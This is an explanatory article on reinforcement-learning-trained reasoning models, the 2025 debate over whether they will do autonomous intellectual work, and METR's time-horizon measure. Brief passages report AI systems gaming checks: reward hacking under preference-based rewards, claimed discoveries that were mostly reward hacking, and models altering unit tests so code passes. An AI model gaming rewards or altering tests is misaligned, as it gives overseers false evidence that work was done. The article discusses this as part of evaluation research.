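# Will reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning do intellectual work on their own, and what would show it?

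## How reasoning models are trained and what working without supervision means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or acts. Developers make one by training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI introduced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a detailed description of how it trained its own in January 2025. Scores on mathematics and programming tests rose steeply. Researchers have since argued over whether the same method leads to systems that do research and other complex intellectual work on their own, and over what evidence would show it.

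### From next-word prediction to trial and error

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over a large body of text and adjust the parameters so that, at each position, the token that actually comes next becomes slightly more probable. To generate text, the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1*. Much of that text was mathematics and code, so when the model continues the text of a problem, it sometimes writes a correct solution.

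Conventional chatbots then go through two more stages, which Sebastian Raschka describes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. In the first, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them. In the second, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and another network, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

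Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a simple program. The model receives a problem and writes several separate attempts, which differ because each token is drawn at random. The program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs code against a set of tests, and usually gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the updated model moves on to the next problems. The program doesn't check the reasoning that led to the result, so training reinforces any style of reasoning that produces correct answers more often.

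The algorithm must decide how strongly to push each attempt up or down. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a widely used answer, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods trained an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group of attempts instead. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

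Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a useful step in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the rest. To limit how much the model changes, the algorithm caps the effect of large shifts in an attempt's probability and adds a penalty that keeps the model near an earlier version of itself.

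| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by a contrast between the correct and the wrong attempts. The standard deviation is largest when half the attempts are correct, so an evenly split group carries the most weight.

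If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With a 5% success rate and eight attempts, about two groups in three are unanimous. Across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are wasted. Larger groups help but take more computation. A problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts to provide 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would give, and a problem that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. *DAPO* (2025) proposes instead to sample more problems than necessary and discard the unanimous groups before each update. Neither remedy helps with a problem that the model never solves, so progress on it has to come from training on easier problems.

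### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed

Both companies tested their models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the conventional model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Using more computation to answer each problem raised o1's score further. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised it to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

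OpenAI also plotted o1's single-attempt accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning and against the computation used to reason about each problem. Accuracy rose smoothly in both plots. The computation axes were logarithmic, meaning that each equal step multiplied the computation, so each further gain in accuracy required more computation than the last. OpenAI did not describe its algorithm, and it hid the raw chains of reasoning from users.

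DeepSeek's publication let others inspect the method. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO alone, starting from the pretrained network and showing it no human examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to getting a correct result and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

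The attempts also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. They began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Some of the late improvement came from a change at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped.

The result is better evidence of how to bring out the ability than of where it came from. Guo and colleagues credit pretraining with supplying plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from, and they note that some web pages in the training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A year earlier, Shao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's majority-vote accuracy but did not change its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k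 attempts is correct. Researchers went on to dispute at length whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

RLVR needs checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can quickly judge right or wrong. Examples are a sum, code that must pass a unit test (a short program that tests one piece of code) and a formal proof. An open-ended task has no automatic check, so someone must judge what is worth doing and whether the result is good.

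In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei breaks checkability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. A sudoku is slow to solve but easy to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits the population.

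Preparation can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem easy to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for a program that would be tedious to read. Wei predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He offered as evidence that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks for any wider claim, because researchers seldom adopt a benchmark unless it is easy to check. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also said that verifiability best predicts which work AI can now learn.

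Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning improved DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, more on math than on general requests. Guo and colleagues measured the model after each stage of training. The reasoning stage raised its score on AIME, a math competition, from 59.0% to 74.0%, but raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests scored by preference, only from 50.1% to 55.8%. The team did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run, and R1 improved little there over DeepSeek's conventional model.

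The team had no dependable rule to program for scoring writing and similar work, so it used reward models. Training with these can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. To limit this, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round. From 2025, developers looked for better ways to reward work that no program can check.

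### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomous intellectual work means carrying a complex intellectual task from the choice of approach to a sound result without human steering. The system doing the work is usually an agent, a model run in a loop with tools so that it can act, see the results and continue. How autonomous an agent is depends on who chooses the problem, who plans the work, who carries it out, who notices errors and who judges the result, and on how long the agent runs without anyone stepping in. An agent can be highly autonomous in one of these respects and not at all in another.

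Published scales of AI autonomy differ most over who chooses the problem. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, an agent plans in detail and runs one experiment after another without waiting for a human, but the researcher still provides the idea, the goals and the measures of success. That agent would rank one level below the top in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a model for mathematics and search, because full autonomy on its scale includes identifying the research objectives. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 requires less autonomy than either scale's top level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

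How long an agent works without intervention is easy to measure, but it counts as evidence only when considered together with the quality of the output. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can set the same agent to consult its user at every step or never. An agent that nobody interrupts may also be making unnoticed mistakes. *The Agentic Researcher* warns that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when its initial plan lacks detail.

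The public record often makes that quality hard to establish. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Nine systems ran in a closed loop, with each round using the results of the previous one. In seven of these, the loop consisted of mechanical re-runs, and in an eighth, the evidence was the developers' own claim. The only one with outside validation inside its loop predated language-model agents. The sample is small, and the reviewers agreed less often on autonomy than on which files were available, so the figures indicate a general pattern more than precise rates.

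### Six phases of AI research

Research on AI itself is the kind of intellectual work that developers are trying hardest to automate, and it offers a way to measure their progress. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six phases. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. OpenAI has since used the six phases to sort its researchers' use of agents.

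| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the work while a human directs it and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a human supervises and corrects it. At 5, AI completes the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the researchers' own estimates, which they call quite subjective.

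Automatic checks are common in the Build and Run phases, where code passes or fails its tests and a training run stays healthy or breaks down. They are scarce in the Decide phase, where it may take months to see whether a choice was wise. Contributors to *ZGCM-1* reported a matching pattern in their project. They rated AI as planning and executing work within human-set goals in experimentation and deployment, but as mostly executing human-specified workflows in the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms. This is one team's judgment of its own work, but it fits King's view in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that human scientists remain better at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable.

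Epoch AI's list is also limited as a measure because it is based on how people do research now. AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, or skip tasks, such as writing memos, that exist only because human colleagues need them.

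## Early 2025: arguments that the method would spread and that it would not

In early 2025 most people in this debate expected reasoning models to keep improving at tasks whose answers can be checked, but they disagreed about the rest of intellectual work. Optimists thought that the same training, with much more computation, would help produce agents able to work alone for days or weeks. Skeptics expected the models to be useful tools, but thought people would still have to choose the problems and recognize the good answers. Writers on both sides made predictions specific enough to check later.

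### The case for rapid progress

*The promise of reasoning models*, Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI, began from the discovery that reinforcement learning works on language models. Reinforcement learning had already produced programs that excelled at games such as Go and StarCraft II, but mathematical reasoning seemed harder because it takes broad knowledge and some creativity. Earlier attempts to improve language models with tree search, which game programs use to explore possible moves, had brought only modest gains before DeepSeek achieved large ones with a simpler method.

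Barnett next argued that developers had barely begun to scale up reinforcement learning. His colleague Ege Erdil estimated that this stage of DeepSeek-R1's training cost about $1 million, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. R1's performance was still rising with more computation, so Barnett expected much better results once companies spent a hundred or more times as much on reinforcement learning. He also thought it could improve models further than pretraining could, because it can reward methods better than any human's.

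Barnett expected the largest gains on what he called pure reasoning tasks, where the pretraining text contains much of the relevant knowledge and a program or another model can easily check the result. Programming puzzles and formal proofs qualify, and he thought legal writing, theoretical science and financial modeling might too, since good work in those fields is fairly easy to recognize. Video editing does not qualify, because few people have written down how to judge whether an edit looks right, and feedback on each decision is slow and expensive. Barnett believed that most economically valuable work presents similar difficulties. He doubted that reasoning models would automate AI research from start to finish within a few years, because much of it depends on experiments.

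In his most precise prediction, he gave a 3-in-5 chance that an AI would surpass the best mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. Given an arbitrary statement and 30 days, the AI would have to find a correct proof or disproof more often than any individual mathematician could in the same time. This tests only the ability to prove or disprove statements, since someone else supplies them.

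Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argued in April 2025 that there was a substantial chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work, by 2030. He identified four sources of progress: larger pretrained models, reinforcement learning for reasoning, more time to think about each problem, and better software for running models as agents. The computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms were making that computation about three times as effective each year. Together these gave a twelvefold annual increase in effective computation, or about 250,000-fold over five years. By Todd's estimate, that was roughly the difference between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs in 2019, and GPT-4.

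Todd expected agents to become useful quite suddenly as they made fewer mistakes. Booking a hotel may take 20 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed about 82% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes them. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes would do better, and one whose mistakes lead to more mistakes might do worse.

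He also extended recent benchmark trends by two years, which gave figures that anyone could check at the end of 2026.

| Test | End of 2024 | Todd's rough extrapolation to end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics problems | 25% | 50% to nearly all |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 9% | 40% to nearly all |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 70% | Nearly all |
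| RE-Bench, seven AI research engineering tasks | Better than experts given 2 hours | Better than experts given 10–100 hours |
| METR's computer tasks, by human working time | 30 minutes | 6 hours |

The evaluation group METR had just begun to publish a trend in the length of tasks AI could complete, which would reach several weeks by the end of 2028 if it continued. Todd did not expect such growth to last much beyond then. Companies could afford $10 billion training runs by 2028, but another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions, and the electricity supply would also become a limit. He concluded that either AI would become capable enough to accelerate research by about 2030, or its progress would slow considerably.

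One objection Todd took especially seriously was that long, poorly defined tasks give no quick feedback to train on, and that the pretraining text contains few examples of how people do them. He replied that models were already handling steadily longer tasks, and that a long task can usually be divided into short ones. But dividing a task helps only if the agent can divide it well, which may be the hardest part of research.

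### How far beyond mathematics and code

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, split the disagreement into two questions. The first was where, beyond mathematics and code, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems. The second was how much training on automatically graded problems improves performance on everything else. She argued that AI would keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of these questions had a favorable answer.

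Her first question is how easily someone can check an answer, which differs from whether a right answer exists. Whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem written to fit a list of constraints has no single correct version, but it is better suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check many such constraints instantly.

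Developers were already trying to extend automatic grading by having one language model judge another's work. A model can grade almost any kind of work, but its scores may not match the quality people care about. Agents offered another source of feedback, since users could mark each task as a success or failure. But a company would need an agent good enough for many people to use before it could collect this feedback in large amounts, and Toner thought no agent was good enough yet.

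There was some evidence that training on one kind of task helped models with others. Before reasoning models, researchers had found that adding code to the pretraining text improved performance on logical problems unrelated to programming. Reasoning models had also picked up habits in training that are useful in most fields, such as checking their work and splitting problems into parts. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, received strong reviews for work outside mathematics. But OpenAI had trained it directly on browsing tasks, so Toner could not tell whether the company had found a way to grade work in a new domain or whether skills from mathematics had made browsing easier to learn.

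She herself guessed that automatic grading would extend to a few more domains, which would cover a small proportion of what people want from AI, and that the wider benefits of this training would then let models learn many other tasks from hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples. She did not know how broad each of those tasks could be. One collection of examples might teach a model to manage an online business, or booking flights and scheduling meetings might each need a separate collection. If the tasks had to be that narrow, people would still have to anticipate each kind of work and prepare the training for it.

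### The bear case

Thane Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that reinforcement learning would make language models reliable in certain fixed settings but bring little improvement outside domains where results are easy to verify. He expected that using models as judges, or letting them reason for longer, might give a one-time gain but would not start a cycle of self-improvement.

He based this on a view of what the models had learned. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but a language model may be excellent at the first and fail at the second. Ruthenis therefore thought that a model was competent only at problems whose solutions appeared in its training data and at problems very close to those. He thought models seemed more general than this because people don't know much about what the data contains. This also makes his view hard to refute, since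 a skeptic can attribute almost any success to some unknown example in the data. Problems that nobody had solved before the model was trained are a better test.

Long projects were a further obstacle, because a growing project accumulates details that match nothing the model has seen. Ruthenis pointed to programming agents that broke down in complex codebases and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops. He thought learning more patterns would postpone these failures but not prevent them.

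Ruthenis expected many misleading reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own. In one example from early 2025, most of the reported improvements turned out to be reward hacking. In another, scientists gave the system a problem that they already knew had an accessible answer, then picked the right hypothesis from the several it produced. Ruthenis estimated that choosing the problem was about 90% of the work. By this argument, a correct result is weak evidence of autonomy unless the record also shows how people chose the problem and how many wrong answers they discarded.

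In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis applied the argument to mathematics and programming, the two fields where verification seems easiest. A proof checker can confirm that one formal statement follows from another, but not that a conjecture is useful or that a subproblem is worth working on. Similarly, a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, and models sometimes altered the tests.

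Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that training on longer problems would teach these skills indirectly. To prove a theorem that takes months of exploration, a model would have to learn which intermediate results are worth proving. He expected developers to double both the number and the average length of their training problems about every six months. Ruthenis objected that a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn. If it almost never chooses the right subproblem, developers would have to run an enormous number of attempts to get one success. GRPO has this problem when every attempt in a group fails. Ruthenis predicted that lengthening the problems gradually would "somehow not work" beyond a certain level of complexity.

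### What would change Ruthenis's mind

Ruthenis made one explicit exception to his predictions. If AI solved mathematics, the rest of them might no longer hold, and he would not know how to estimate the consequences. He did not define "solved", and he expected that this would not happen. But he mostly expected models to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years.

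Asked what else would change his mind, he listed:

- language models becoming useful for generating hypotheses in his own field, agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems
- competent people starting to follow models' advice on business ideas and research directions, instead of directing the models
- OpenAI's next reasoning model, o4, playing games like Pokémon well without training for them
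- a model scoring well on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize
- agents building a very large codebase to solve a new problem without human help, or all competent programmers handing over the writing of code to AI
- reasoning skills spreading in ways that are harder to measure but that look alarming to him

A critic complained that these tests amounted to waiting until AGI had arrived, with no intermediate steps. Another participant answered that AI might pass some of them without being generally intelligent, just as chess programs had succeeded at a task once thought to require general intelligence. Ruthenis accepted part of the complaint. He had wanted to show that evidence could prove him wrong, and he thought that whatever eventually persuaded him would probably be something subtle he had not anticipated.

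Ruthenis also made three predictions for the end of 2025. Models would not consistently suggest useful and non-obvious directions for his research. They would not play unfamiliar games competently using only skills carried over from pretraining and from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. And despite those skills, they would still fail simple trick questions, such as what 9.11 minus 9.9 is. He gave his overall view an 80% chance of being right and each prediction a 95% chance if it was, which implies a 76% chance that his view and any given prediction were both right. The game and trick-question predictions are hard to judge because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on.

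### Whether language models had discovered anything

In February 2025 the researcher Cole Wyeth argued that language models "have never done anything important." He wrote that they had memorized more than any human could but had proved no theorem anyone cared about and contributed no new insight to any science. Wyeth thought that learning to predict text was much easier than learning to plan. He expected reinforcement learning to make models better coding assistants but not to let them make discoveries by themselves.

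Abram Demski published the challenge and asked for counterexamples. He began with a secondhand story about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained the likely cause and proposed a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. Other cases had better documentation, but the model's own contribution was hard to isolate:

- Google's AI co-scientist proposed five hypotheses about a question in biology. One matched a result that the scientists had already obtained but not published. Skeptics replied that the team had published a related finding and supplied it to the system, and that several guesses make a match more likely.
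- Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write millions of programs and kept the best. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, a recognized mathematical problem. Skeptics considered the model only one component of a search that engineers had set up for the purpose.
- The mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez credited language models with suggesting a conjecture and finding a clearer proof of it. But the authors had already proved it themselves, and they selected the new proof from many bad ones.

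Wyeth said that the last case changed his view slightly, and that he would find it convincing if mathematicians who worked this way began to outperform those working alone. He would also accept a proof of any open conjecture that nobody had constructed for an AI to prove, a standard that is easy to apply. He ultimately wanted to see new concepts, which a proof may or may not contain.

A participant in Demski's discussion thought that this way of assigning credit would hide progress. Mathematicians often produce many half-formed ideas, reject most of them and develop the rest. If a model produces the ideas and a person rejects the bad ones, the model is already doing part of what people call insight. Observers who give the person all the credit will see no progress until the model can do the whole job, and will then be surprised. The objection is reasonable as a point about how much a model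 contributes, but a model working without supervision must also do the rejecting.

### Two scenarios and Amdahl's law

At the start of 2025, Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he considered plausible. He defined AGI as AI that could replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

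In the slow scenario, benchmark scores keep rising, but the gains stay within self-contained tasks with clear answers. Agents lose track of their plans and can't find the information they need. Solving these problems takes breakthroughs as large as reasoning models, which arrive only every few years. AI makes AI researchers about twice as fast. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it has not drastically changed society.

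In Newman's fast scenario, models generate their own training data, so companies can use computation in place of scarce text and, eventually, researchers. People still have to supply much of the creativity, but AI runs so many experiments that useful discoveries turn up anyway. Further breakthroughs let models keep notes and learn from experience, and agents become widely useful in 2026. Newman admitted he had no clear idea how models would learn to handle messy real-world problems so quickly, but he included this step because the scenario could not work without it. Even then, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky advances.

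Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of a job s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 60 of them tenfold. Those 60 hours shrink to 6, but the other 40 remain, so the job takes 46 hours, a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would take 40 hours, a speedup of 2.5 times.

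| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | That part 1,000 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, widening the range of work it can do matters much more than making it faster still. But the formula assumes that the work itself stays the same. In Newman's fast scenario the work changes, because researchers whose experiments cost almost nothing can try thousands of ideas instead of thinking hard about which few to test. This is less practical when the experiments are expensive, as large training runs are.

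### Newman's indicators

Newman thought the most important sign would be how much AI was accelerating AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it. He therefore listed signs that the public could observe.

| Indicator | What would suggest the fast scenario |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | o3 performs as well in use as on tests, and at least one more major advance follows in 2025 |
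| Tasks without clear answers | The training methods extend to them, while work in mathematics, science and programming becomes more reliable |
| Work outside the chat window | AI can draft a marketing campaign after finding the relevant material in a company's files |
| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes, and more resistance to deliberate attempts to trick the model |
| Agents | Wide use of agents that plan coherently for several hours, with months in prospect |
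| Real use on long tasks | People give AI progressively longer tasks and find the wait and cost worthwhile |
| Adoption beyond enthusiasts | AI adapts to a workplace as a new employee would |
| Larger models | A bigger model improves on many fronts at once, preferably before the end of 2025 |
| Spending | Investment in data centers keeps growing by a similar factor each year |
| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as reasoning models, probably including continuous learning |

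In the fast scenario, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow adoption would be ambiguous evidence, because regulation and habit can delay the use of even very capable systems. Spending is easy to measure, but it partly reflects investors' hopes. The indicators most relevant to autonomous intellectual work concern agents and tasks without clear answers, where success is also hardest to measure.

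### Later updates

Ruthenis kept to his position in mid-2025, when a researcher described using Claude Opus 4 to help turn a rough intuition into a proof. The model worked well from detailed notes but soon made mistakes when it went beyond them, and OpenAI's o3-pro produced convincing proofs with hidden errors. Ruthenis said he had expected models to get better at understanding material people gave them. He would be more concerned if they rapidly improved at developing new ideas on their own, and he acknowledged that this might already be happening.

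In the summer of 2025 Wyeth still suspected that much of the recent progress was illusory, and he predicted that METR's measurements would show this before models reached eight-hour tasks. By late 2025 he wrote that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could improve, although he still saw no convincing original insights from them. In early 2026 he conceded a bet with Kokotajlo about task lengths after Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than he had expected. He now thought AGI would more likely than not arrive very soon, and he began moving to research that could produce results sooner.

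## From March 2025: measuring how long a task a model can finish

The bet that Wyeth conceded was about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and both sides of the debate soon used it as evidence. A horizon of one hour is easier to relate to work outside the benchmark than a score of 70%, because people measure their own work in hours.

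### Timing people and running agents

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied its seven research engineering tasks, each rated at eight hours. The team wrote another 66 tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds to measure models from before 2023 as well.

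| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

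METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and timed them. They had about five years' experience on average, but no prior knowledge of the project they worked on. The team used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

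Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the team set the pass mark at a human level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updated as new models came out, adds that several people review any run that looks like reward hacking before its score counts.

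### From success rates to a horizon

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits a curve to this decline:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and P is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 1 hour to 2 hours lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 8 hours to 16. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

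Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives log₂(h/t) ≈ 2.31, so h/t is about 5 and the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

| Task length | 15 min | 48 min | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

This matches the finding by Kwa and colleagues that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Both figures come from the same h and β, so they are not independent. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, pointed out for METR in January 2026 that a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at the hardest tasks, because the fitted curve becomes less steep.

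### The seven-month doubling

The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In a later version of the paper that includes o3, Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The team was more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models in the same direction.

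The researchers also read samples of failed runs to see what had improved. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. However, o1's failures were on harder tasks. This counts against Ruthenis's expectation that agents would keep getting stuck in loops, at least on tasks of this length. But half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, which is also a serious weakness in an unsupervised agent.

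### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks, so METR revised the collection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | New 95% interval |
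|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days. But it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so recent progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributed the change mainly to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two collections share 155 tasks, so the revision does not independently confirm the trend.

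### What a horizon does not mean

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model can run. METR reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR is interested in work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

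The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ greatly. METR's example is GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

A horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job a model can replace. METR's timings are closest to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't yet know the project, while most professionals already know theirs. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a few real issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer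 between 13 and 48 minutes.

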